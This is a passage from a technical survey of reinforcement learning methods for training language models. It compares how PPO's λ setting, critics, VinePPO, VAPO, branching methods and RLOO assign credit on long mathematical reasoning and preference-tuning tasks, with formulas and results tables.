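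When λ is below 1, the advantage uses the critic's later predictions, which depend on which token the policy chose, so their errors no longer cancel. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time after one token and 40% after another, but the critic predicts 50% and 55%. With λ = 0, training favours the worse token no matter how many responses it samples, while with λ = 1 it favours the better one on average. Lowering λ introduces this bias but reduces noise, because the advantage depends less on how the rest of the response happened to turn out.

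### Why the usual λ fails on long responses

The customary value of λ is 0.95. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a survey from 2026, still gives it as the setting for language models. For a response of a few dozen tokens it is a moderate compromise. For a long one it removes the actual reward from nearly all the advantages, because the weight $\lambda^n$ shrinks exponentially:

| Tokens still to come | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 |
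|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

In a response of 10,000 tokens, then, the correctness of the answer directly affects the advantage estimates for only about the last hundred tokens. The estimates for the other 9,900 depend on how the critic's predictions change over the few dozen tokens after each one.

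The setting came from tasks where this matters less. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that rewards in robot simulations and Atari games accumulate throughout an episode, so their total is very noisy and a low λ removes much of that noise. A single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of a response has bounded variance, however long the response is. Ahmadian and colleagues had made a similar case for a high λ in preference tuning after trying several values.

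The decay can also spoil the critic's own training. Many programs train the critic to predict $\hat A_t+V_\phi(s_t)$ instead of $R$, with the same λ as for the policy. At λ = 0.95, the target for an early token then consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for slightly later tokens. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that this also makes the usual check on a critic unreliable. That check is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for. In their run with λ = 0.99, it quickly rose to almost 1 because the critic was predicting targets made from its own output, while training stayed unstable.

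### The collapse of long reasoning under PPO

Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using the standard recipe of λ = 0.95 and a critic initialized from a reward model. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The answer-checking program did not score length, so the cause had to be in the advantages.

Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the critic's starting weights. A reward model learns to judge complete responses, so it gives unfinished ones low scores. A critic that starts from a reward model's weights therefore predicts higher values towards the end of a response, even when the chance of success has not changed. Most one-step errors are then positive, and GAE adds them up, so earlier tokens receive larger positive advantages. Yuan and colleagues concluded that this preference for early tokens shortened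 the responses.

That account is incomplete, because a bonus that depended only on a token's position would cancel on average, like any baseline. Differences in the bonus between possible next tokens do not cancel. A token that starts the final answer makes the response look more complete than one that starts another check, so the critic's prediction rises more and the token gets a larger advantage. This would reward the policy for finishing early, which fits the observed collapse.

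VC-PPO ("value-calibrated PPO") makes two changes to PPO. The first is *value pretraining*. Before reinforcement learning starts, the policy is kept fixed while the critic is trained to predict the final rewards of responses sampled from it. The loss drops quickly at first, as the predictions move into the right range, and then slowly, as the critic learns which partial responses are promising. The second change, *decoupled GAE*, uses a separate λ for each network. The critic's targets use λ = 1, so they equal the final rewards, while the policy's advantages keep a lower λ to limit noise.

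With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems was:

| Method | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 0.90 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | no critic | 35.8% |

The jump from 5.6% to over 40% is far too large to be chance, and it shows that the failure came from how engineers trained critics, which they could change. The ablations provide less evidence about the separate λ. The run labelled as lacking a separate λ has the same scores on AIME and on a set of science questions as the run with λ = 1 for the policy. It therefore seems to have used λ = 1 for both networks, so it tests the effect of a high λ on the policy but not the effect of a low λ on the critic.

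When λ is below 1, errors in the critic's later predictions bias the policy gradient, even if the critic is trained separately. Yuan and colleagues also state that a separately trained critic adds no bias for any λ, but their derivation removes only the baseline $V_\phi(s_t)$ and leaves the later predictions in the formula. Training the critic on final rewards makes the prediction errors smaller.

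With the length limit doubled, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on the AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. The two methods scored about the same outside mathematics, which supplied most of the training data. VC-PPO scored 48.8% on the science questions and 12.8% on programming problems, while GRPO scored 49.4% and 12.6%.

### Whether the policy should use λ = 1

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, λ = 1 was the worst of the four settings for the policy, but Hu, Zhang and colleagues found it better than λ = 0.95. Their plain PPO runs with λ = 1 trained steadily without value pretraining, and the training reward levelled off at about 0.8. With λ = 0.95, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable.

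The large batch size is probably part of the explanation. Each policy update in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used 8,192 responses, 64 for each of 128 prompts. Averaging over that many responses makes the extra noise at λ = 1 tolerable, but it can't remove the bias at λ = 0.95. The critic was also untrained at the start, which only adds some noise at λ = 1 but misdirects the policy at λ = 0.95.

Qi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the best λ depends on how good the critic is. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% reward. Standard PPO collapsed even with λ = 1. PPO's clipping rule limits the relative change in a token's probability. Training became stable when they limited the absolute change instead, so the critic did not cause the collapse. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again,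 partly because the critic's predictions could fall outside 0 to 1, the range of possible expected rewards. Forcing them into that range stabilised training at λ = 0.99, and using final rewards as the critic's targets improved it further.

With these repairs, λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME peaked early and then declined. With λ = 1, learning was slower but accuracy did not decline in this way. A λ that depended on response length gave the best compromise.

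Useful values of λ can be very close to 1. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's report on R1 compared only 0.95 and 1. That comparison would miss a setting such as 0.999888, which outperformed 1 in *Le Critique*'s own test.

### VAPO and length-adaptive λ

If a fixed λ is too low for long responses and perhaps too high for short ones, it can vary with length. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, proposed

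$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

for a response of $l$ tokens. The weights $1,\lambda,\lambda^2,\dots$ in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is a rough measure of how many tokens ahead the estimate looks. At λ = 0.95 that is 20 tokens. Under the new rule it is $\alpha l$, a fixed fraction of the response.

At the first token the final reward has a weight of about $\lambda^l$. For a long response,

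$$\lambda^{l}=\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}\Big)^{l}\approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

because $(1-x/l)^l$ approaches $e^{-x}$ as $l$ grows. The length drops out. With α = 0.5 the weight is 0.133 for 100 tokens and 0.135 for both 1,000 and 10,000. Only α matters:

| α | Weight of the final reward at the first token | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Yue and colleagues |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | Wei and colleagues |
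| 0.4 | 0.08 | Qi and colleagues |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | Wei and colleagues |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | Wei and colleagues |

The last four values come from *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which compared three settings to see how much a policy should rely on its critic. The formula requires $\alpha l$ greater than 1, so the paper sets λ to 0 for very short responses.

VAPO's choice of α = 0.05 still leaves the beginning of a long response with almost no direct signal from the reward. For a 10,000-token response, it gives λ = 0.998. The reward's weight is then 0.37 at 500 tokens from the end, compared with about 10⁻¹¹ for a fixed λ of 0.95. Halfway through the response, it is only 0.00005. The gain from the adaptive rule must therefore come from a longer stretch of direct signal near the end, and from averaging changes in the critic's estimates over hundreds of tokens instead of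 20. For responses under 400 tokens, the rule gives a λ below 0.95.

VAPO combines this rule with six other changes to PPO. Yue and colleagues tested the changes by removing them one at a time when training a 32-billion-parameter model. The full method scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5% for plain PPO.

| Component | What it does | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | Trains the critic before the policy | 11% |
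| Separate λ | Trains the critic on final rewards | 33% |
| Length-adaptive λ | Replaces the policy's fixed 0.95 | 45% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Lets a token's probability rise by 28% instead of 20% before clipping | 46% |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token in the batch equal weight, whatever the length of its response | 53% |
| Extra loss on correct responses | Raises their probability directly | 54% |
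| Repeated sampling | Uses 512 prompts with 16 responses each instead of 8,192 prompts with one | 55% |

Value pretraining and the separate λ matter most, consistent with Yuan and colleagues' diagnosis. The comparison also tests a case missing from their ablations. Without a separate λ, the critic learned from decayed rewards, and accuracy fell by 27 points.

With α = 0.05, the critic-based advantages barely connect early tokens to the final reward. The extra loss on correct responses may compensate for this, because it gives all tokens of a correct response equal credit for that reward. On fresh responses, its gradient is proportional to that of REINFORCE without a baseline.

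DAPO, which has no critic, had reached 50% from the same starting model. VAPO matched that score with 60% as many updates and reached 60% within 5,000 updates, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60% or 61%. This was good evidence that PPO with a critic could beat a strong group-based method on long reasoning. The critic may not account for the whole ten-point lead, because VAPO also uses an extra loss on correct responses that DAPO lacks, and it scored 54% without that loss. The lead also depends on the settings, since VAPO with a fixed λ scored lower than DAPO. The update counts don't include the computation needed to train the critic.

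The table's result for repeated sampling is surprising. By the calculation in the section on group size, one response per prompt should be best if the critic is accurate, but 16 per prompt did better. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between right and wrong responses to the same prompt. It would also be explained if the critic still misjudges the difficulty of many prompts, because those errors partly cancel across several responses to the same prompt.

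### Predictions that stay too flat

Even a critic with good starting weights and unbiased targets can miss changes in value within a response. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) stopped each of 64 responses at 19 intermediate points and had the same policy finish it at least 128 times from each point. The share of correct endings gives a close estimate of the true value at that point. These estimates often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. During training, the critic got better at separating right responses from wrong ones overall, but its predictions varied less within each response.

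They connect the flatness to the use of one target for all positions. With $\bar v$ for the average prediction over a response, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2 .$$

The second part penalises any variation in the predictions within a response. With unlimited data, the loss would still be smallest at the true values. But on any single response, flat predictions give a lower loss than varied ones with the same average, and the critic is trained on too few similar responses to overcome this. Neighbouring positions also share nearly all their text, so their gradients are similar, and thousands of them push the predictions in the same direction.

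The remedy is to train the critic on fewer positions. Li, Yan and colleagues applied the loss at only 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with one more position near the end of long ones. The critic's error at those three points fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was:

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse critic training |
|---|---|---|---|
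| 4 billion parameters | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

Three positions chosen at random gave 36.6% on the smaller model, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so their spacing matters as well as their number. The gain on the larger model is modest.

A flat critic can still serve as a baseline. If its predictions were constant within each response, λ = 1 would give every token in a response the same advantage, and PPO would act like RLOO with a learned baseline for each prompt. But a flat critic can't tell good steps from bad ones, which is the main reason for having a critic at every token. The problem is worse when λ is below 1, because most advantages then consist of changes in the critic's prediction, and those changes are almost zero.

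Other fixes change the critic. *TPPO* (2026) trains it to model how the value changes along the response, and reached higher accuracy than a standard critic with a similar loss. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses critics that generate text to produce their estimates, and found that these improve more with model size than standard critics do.

A more accurate critic does not always produce a better policy. Training discards the critic at the end, so the critic can use information that the policy must not have access to, such as the reference solution. In a mathematics test by Wei and colleagues, a critic with that information explained 97% of the variation in reward at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic without it. But the resulting policies differed by less than one percentage point at every batch size. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response,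 where most of the later steps are still undecided.

### What a critic costs

The most obvious drawback of a critic is the memory needed to train it, which RLOO avoids by not having one. Training stores the critic's weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. In the usual mixed-precision setup, these take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter critic, not counting the intermediate results of each pass.

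A smaller critic needs less memory and computation. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that a 0.6-billion-parameter critic could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy, though not as well as a full-sized critic. Averaging two small critics hardly helped when they started from the same weights and saw the same data, because they made nearly the same predictions. Training each critic on a different half of the responses to every prompt made their predictions differ. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics trained this way guided a 14-billion-parameter policy better than a full-sized critic did. This design cut peak memory by 20% and saved about 20 seconds per training step.

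A critic's added computation matters less when responses are slow to generate. Training a full-sized critic on a response takes about as much computation as training the policy on it. Wei and colleagues trained a model to carry out command-line tasks, and generation took about 80% of the GPU time under GRPO, so adding a critic should raise the total by roughly a fifth. At their largest batch size, where the methods tied in accuracy, GRPO used 18% to 29% less GPU time than PPO.

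With small batches, the critic saved more compute than it used. PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. These figures exclude value pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and served all the PPO runs. Even with all of those hours added to this one run, PPO would use less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO.

A group baseline needs several responses per prompt, but it does not have to generate more responses in total. Qi and colleagues report that their critic matched or beat a group baseline while sampling one response per prompt instead of 16. Both methods generated the same total number of responses, because the group baseline used a sixteenth as many prompts. The disadvantages of a group are less variety of prompts, some extra noise from the imprecise baseline, and time spent waiting for the slowest response. Early successes with critics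 also sampled many responses per prompt, 64 in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and 16 in VAPO. A critic has a clearer advantage where a prompt cannot be repeated, as in a live conversation with a user.

The effort of tuning a critic is harder to measure. The leave-one-out baseline has one setting, the group size. A critic requires choices of starting weights, learning rate, number of updates per step, length of pretraining and two values of λ. In these studies, the critic's learning rate ranges from two to ten times the policy's. Pretraining can be too short or too long. Yuan and colleagues found that after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

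## Credit for individual steps within a response

The usual argument for training a critic is that it gives each token its own credit. This argument combines two different benefits: less noise at later tokens, and a judgement of a particular step that differs from the outcome of the whole response. Whether a critic provides the second benefit depends on λ.

### A choice between two plans

Suppose a policy begins each response by choosing plan A or plan B with equal probability. Plan A succeeds half the time and plan B never does, so the value at the prompt is 0.25. In the table, everything after the plan counts as one step, the critic is exact, and the leave-one-out baseline is set to its average of 0.25.

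| Response | Step | Leave-one-out | Exact critic, λ = 1 | Exact critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, right (25%) | Choice of plan | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| | The rest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plan A, wrong (25%) | Choice of plan | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| | The rest | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Plan B, wrong (50%) | Choice of plan | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| | The rest | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

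When a response chooses plan A, the good choice, and then fails, leave-one-out gives that choice an advantage of −0.25. The exact critic at λ = 1 gives the same advantage because it also compares the final reward with the value at the prompt. The critic gives the choice +0.25 only at λ = 0, where it replaces the final reward with the value after the plan, 0.5.

*EPIG-Tree* (2026) objects that GRPO penalizes a good action when bad luck spoils it. That is true of a single response, but over many responses plan A's credit is 0.75 as often as −0.25, so it averages +0.25, the same value that λ = 0 gives every time.

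Once the policy has chosen plan B, nothing it writes afterward can change the outcome. The exact critic gives these later tokens an advantage of 0, while leave-one-out gives them −0.25. The −0.25 multiplies scores that average to zero once the plan is fixed, so it adds noise to the gradient but no bias.

At λ = 1, even a perfect critic changes only the variance of the gradient. To credit a step differently from the outcome, training has to replace the final reward with a reliable intermediate value.

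### How much noise exact values would remove

Adding up the average squared advantages of the two steps gives 0.375 for leave-one-out, 0.3125 for the exact critic at λ = 1 and 0.1875 at λ = 0. The last figure is also the variance of the reward, $0.25\times0.75$. This holds for any number of steps $m$. With exact values, step advantages are successive changes in a forecast of the reward, and such changes are uncorrelated, so

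$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbb E\big[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(r)=p(1-p),$$

where $V_t$ is the value before step $t$, $V_{m+1}$ is the final reward and $p$ is the success rate on the prompt. Uniform credit with an exact prompt baseline gives $m\,p(1-p)$ instead. If the scores of different steps are similar in size, exact step values therefore reduce the noise by roughly a factor of $m$. An exact critic at λ = 1 falls in between, and helps most when responses are won or lost early.

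### VinePPO: sampling the values

Having the policy finish a partial response several times, as Li, Yan and colleagues did to check critics, can also supply values for training. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this:

1. Sample eight responses to each question and split them into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
2. From the beginning of each step, have the current policy write nine fresh continuations, and average their rewards to estimate the value there.
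3. Give all tokens in a step the same advantage, the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it.
4. Update the policy on the original responses with PPO's clipped objective. The continuations serve only to estimate values.

Before clipping, the gradient estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations, because the continuations that start before a step do not depend on which step the policy then took. The estimate is still noisy. Where the true value is 0.5, an average of nine rewards has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.24. Most steps change the chance of success by much less than that. However, the sampled difference has less than a quarter of the variance of the final reward, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 at the same point. The noise disappears as the value approaches 0 or 1.

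In one of the paper's examples, the policy finds the vertex of a parabola by completing the square. The two lines that do this receive advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six receive 0. In another example, two routine and correct lines of algebra receive −0.3 and 0.4. Sampling noise may explain part of these values, since an estimate that is too low at the boundary between two steps lowers the advantage of the first and raises that of the second.

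Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained an ordinary PPO critic and compared its predictions and the nine-continuation estimates with averages over 256 continuations. For a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of those averages rose gradually to 65%, compared with 70% to 90% for the nine-continuation estimates. This threshold is easier to meet where the outcome is nearly certain. An average of nine rewards can never come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, for example, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9.

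In a more relevant test, the critic scored five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, it did little better than chance at ranking the best one highest, although its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can reach explained variance that high just by telling easy problems from hard ones.

VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both MATH and GSM8K, ahead of PPO, RLOO and GRPO, with both the 1.1- and 7-billion-parameter models. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, but VinePPO also generated continuations beyond those. The paper does not test whether RLOO would have matched VinePPO if it had used the same extra generation for more responses.

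Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between VinePPO and PPO to better value estimates. But their PPO run used λ = 1, the best setting in their search, while VinePPO's formula takes one-step differences in value, as λ = 0 does. At λ = 1, the critic's poor ranking of steps could not bias the policy's updates. The experiment therefore shows that sampled step values worked better than noisy whole-response outcomes, but not how much a more accurate critic would have helped PPO at λ = 1.

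A VinePPO training step took 583 seconds with the larger model, compared with 312 for PPO, and 380 seconds with the smaller model, compared with 80. However, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps with the larger model and 9 times fewer with the smaller. The reported time savings are 1.5-fold and 3-fold, respectively. The first agrees with the average step times, but for the smaller model the saving calculated from those times is only about 1.9-fold.

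These responses had at most 1,024 tokens. For a response with ten equal steps, generating nine continuations from the start of each step adds about 50 times as many tokens as the response itself. With 100 steps, it adds about 450 times as many. By the calculation above, even exact values would reduce the noise only about tenfold with ten steps and a hundredfold with 100. Spending the same tokens on additional ordinary responses would reduce it 50-fold and 450-fold, respectively. VinePPO can still take less time, because it does not train on its continuations and can generate many short ones in parallel. That advantage shrinks when generation takes most of the computation, as in many agent tasks.

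### GRPO-λ: weighting tokens by position

*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) aims to assign finer credit without a critic or extra sampling. It starts from an exact rearrangement of PPO's gradient that multiplies each prediction error by a decaying sum of the scores of the tokens up to that point, instead of giving each token GAE's sum of later prediction errors.

GRPO has no critic and hence no prediction errors, so the method puts the advantage of the whole response in place of every one of them. For a newly sampled response, a token with $n$ tokens after it then receives that advantage multiplied by

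$$1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{n}=\frac{1-\lambda^{n+1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

At λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1 for the last token, 64 for a token with 100 tokens after it, and almost 100 for tokens much further from the end. It depends only on the token's position. In the two-plan example, plan A would still get a negative advantage in every failed response, so GRPO-λ does not evaluate individual steps as VinePPO does.

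GRPO-λ raised the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 42.9% with GRPO to 45.1%, and that of a three-billion-parameter model from 14.2% to 20.0%, across five mathematics benchmarks and several training sets. The source of the gain is unclear. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that a simpler variant performed about as well, although it multiplies each token's loss by a weight that rises from 1 at the first token to almost 100, the reverse of the pattern above. If opposite weightings help equally, the gain probably does not come from better credit for particular steps. GRPO-λ also limits negative advantages to −0.1, which greatly weakens the push away from wrong responses and could account for some of the improvement.

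### Sampling at fewer points

Later methods reduce the computation needed for sampled values by estimating them at fewer points in a response. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) divides a response into segments longer than VinePPO's steps, and reports that token-level advantages performed only slightly better than segment-level ones. A second version samples responses as a tree, so that they share their beginnings. With three layers and six branches at every node, the tree contains 216 complete responses but requires only 258 segments, instead of the 648 needed to sample each response separately.

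*Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the leave-one-out baseline within a tree of attempts. It trains agents that work in software environments whose state a program can save and restore. The method runs one attempt to the end, returns to the points where the policy was least certain of its next action, and tries other actions from there. Each continuation's baseline is the average reward of the other continuations from the same point.

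With $K$ siblings, the variance of the advantage falls by $K/(K-1)$ times the variance of the value at the branch point. In the two-plan example, branching after the plan removes a third of the advantage's variance. A sibling's reward minus the average reward of the others is a sampled counterpart of the λ = 1 advantage, so branching reduces noise without providing a new assessment of the step.

Comparing siblings that all follow plan A can show which ways of carrying it out work best, but not whether plan A is better than plan B. A method by He and colleagues passes the siblings' advantages back to earlier steps with a decay. They prove that these advantages average to zero once the shared beginning is fixed, so the advantages carry no information about whether that beginning was good. Removing this part of the method still lowered success by about two percentage points, which the published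 formula does not explain. A method can credit the shared beginning by using the siblings' average reward to estimate its value.

The branching method beat RLOO on all three tasks, including by 67.8% to 60.4% on the shopping simulator WebShop. RLOO used 8 attempts per task. The branching method produces 13 by default, but according to the paper, these were subsampled to match RLOO. The paper's test of branch width, with about 13 attempts in each case, is a better-controlled comparison. Success was 62.4% without branching and 67.8% with four siblings per branch.

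The choice of branch points also matters. Branching at equally spaced points gave 65.2%, and branching where the policy was most certain gave 60.8%, which was lower than the run without branching. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) proposes branching when an attempt reaches a state that an earlier successful attempt at the same task had reached.

**Testing one segment.** *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents PROVER, a method that measures values at only two points. A separate language model compares successful and failed attempts and picks a short segment of a successful one that may explain its success. The policy then writes eight continuations from before the segment and eight from after it. If the success rate is higher after the segment, training adds the increase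 to the segment's ordinary advantage.

They tested it on a household simulator, WebShop and a search task. Their GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it matches RLOO apart from step size. Average success over the three tasks was:

| Method | Source of step credit | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with PROVER's extra responses | None | 53.6% | 59.8% |
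| GiGPO | Actions taken from a state that recurs within the group | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| Segment Policy Optimization, fixed segments | Sampled values at every boundary | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| Segment Policy Optimization, tree | Sampled values in a tree | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| CriticSearch | A language model's verdict on each action | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | Sampled values around one chosen segment | 59.4% | 64.4% |

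The results average three evaluations, not repeated training runs. Sampling at many fixed points barely raised the larger model's score and lowered the smaller model's. PROVER gained four to five points while generating only 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO. Its advantage came from how it chose segments. With randomly chosen segments and the same sampling, the larger model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO.

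PROVER's update is biased, however, because it keeps only positive differences. At a success rate of 50%, a segment with no effect still gets an average bonus of about 0.1 from sampling error. Jung and colleagues prove only that the difference is unbiased before this selection.

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) approximates the values between segments from statistics of the existing group, without additional sampling. In the two-plan example, a trainer could do this by comparing each response only with others that chose the same plan, if the group contained enough of them.

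### Relying on a critic over longer stretches

A critic can also provide intermediate values, and its estimates may be more reliable over a long stretch of text than over one token. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses a critic to value whole segments of a tool call, so it can reward a good query and penalise a poor reading of the result within the same response. The segment advantages still add up to the final reward minus the value at the prompt.

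Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, often do without the final reward. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs of up to 50,000 tokens. The policy is given the beginning of an earlier response and writes 16 continuations of 10,000 tokens each. The critic then estimates the value of the point each continuation reaches. A continuation's advantage is its value minus the group's average, so an error the critic makes equally on all 16 cancels, as in RLOO.

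The method uses the critic on a problem only after the critic's recent errors on that problem have been small and the policy has found at least one correct proof. Until then, it runs every continuation to the end and uses the real reward. The model's best score on 60 olympiad problems was 20.6%, compared with 18.5% with GRPO, and it passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. GRPO needed far more computation even when it started from the same kind of partial responses, so the starting points alone do not explain the gain.

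Both restrictions on the critic mattered. Using the critic on every problem once its overall error was low gave a score of 13.1% at step 40, compared with 15.3% when each problem was also checked. With stretches of 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the score peaked at 16.6%.

The critic's advantages had a correlation of only 0.39 with advantages based on final rewards, but final rewards are a noisy standard for judging a step. In the two-plan example, even the exact λ = 0 advantage of the plan choice has a correlation of only 0.58 with the reward-based one. A more serious limitation is that the method has to check each problem against real rewards, which requires training to return to the same problems, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

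### When uniform credit is enough

Giving every step the same credit loses little when few steps change the outcome and the batch is large enough to average out the noise at the others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often steps matter by sampling 50 continuations from every step of mathematics responses. Consequential steps were relatively rare, and responses to easy problems often had none. In 61% of the responses from a small model that reasons at length, the policy's chance of reaching the right answer was above 50% at the first step and stayed there throughout. If the value barely changes within a response, the exact advantage of each step is close to zero.

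A rare step can still largely determine whether a response is correct. In one geometry solution, checking the coordinates of a single point raised the chance of a correct answer from about 52% to 94%, while a similar-looking check earlier had no effect. Uniform credit gives the same advantage to both checks and hundreds of other steps, so learning which one helped takes many responses.

A critic may also struggle to find consequential steps. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify these steps from the text, and even a model trained for the task did poorly on correct responses, though it came close to the attainable accuracy on incorrect ones. Inaccurate judgments about steps do less harm when they only determine where to sample, as in PROVER, than when they are used as the advantage.

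When answers are short and take little compute to generate, sampling more responses and using a leave-one-out baseline is usually the simpler way to reduce noise. Step-level values are more useful when each attempt is long and takes a lot of compute, provided that the trainer can restore intermediate states for a few well-chosen tests or check the critic against real outcomes.

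## Head-to-head results on preference tuning and mathematics

Researchers first compared RLOO with PPO on language models in preference tuning, where responses are often only a few dozen tokens long. Comparisons on mathematics came later, with longer responses, and most of them used GRPO. In both areas, the outcome depends heavily on PPO's λ.

### The case for dropping the critic

In 2024 Ahmadian and colleagues argued that preference tuning doesn't have the high variance that PPO is designed to reduce. PPO reduces variance with a critic and a low λ, which matters when a policy starts from random weights. The earlier studies that found REINFORCE too noisy for text used models that started from random or weak weights. A language model that has already learned to follow instructions puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the most likely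 token held about 60% of the probability after the first step, and the top 16 tokens held more than 90%. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that reducing variance further isn't worth the added bias. Because the reward comes only at the end, they also treated the whole response as one action, which needs no critic.

The measurement is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. If the most likely token had a probability of 60% at each of 60 steps, the policy would produce the most likely continuation only about once in 20 trillion samples. Concentrated token probabilities therefore don't make whole responses alike. The noise in the gradient depends on how much rewards and scores differ between responses, and training results are better evidence.

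They trained the Llama model with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward increased at each step up to λ = 1. However, the sweep is coarse because they tested nothing between 0.95 and 1. In a 50-token response, the final reward has a weight of about 0.08 at the first token when λ is 0.95, and practically none when λ is 0.5 or 0. At λ = 0.99, the weight would be 0.6.

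In the clipping test mentioned in the first section, dropping the probability ratio altogether, as well as the limits on it, slightly raised the reward at λ = 1. Training took only two gradient steps on each batch, so the responses always came from a model close to the current one. The result therefore provides little evidence about training that reuses each batch many times.

### Win rates and where the gap came from

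The main experiments covered two tasks. One was TL;DR, in which the policy summarises Reddit posts, and the other was HH. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on both, and the Llama model on HH only. Within each task and model, every method that used a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers to 1,000 test prompts with a reference answer. The win rates, in percent, were:

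| Method | Baseline | Responses per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, with λ = 1 | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Running average of all rewards | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO | Leave-one-out | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO | Leave-one-out | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

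RLOO with k = 4 beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The methods between them in the table help to break down these gaps.

Vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic, sets λ to 1 and removes clipping and the probability ratio. Its win rates were 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points higher than PPO's, which is 27%, 50% and 63% of the gap between PPO and leave-one-out. Both methods learn their baseline with a critic, so these gains aren't evidence for the leave-one-out baseline. The paper doesn't state which λ PPO used for these win rates. Clipping made little difference in the separate test, so the most likely cause of the gains is that PPO used a λ below 1.

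Replacing the critic with a running average of past rewards added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a difference between two methods is about two points, so none of these gains is clear. This is still a poor result for the critic, which can learn that some prompts are harder than others, while the running average is the same for every prompt.

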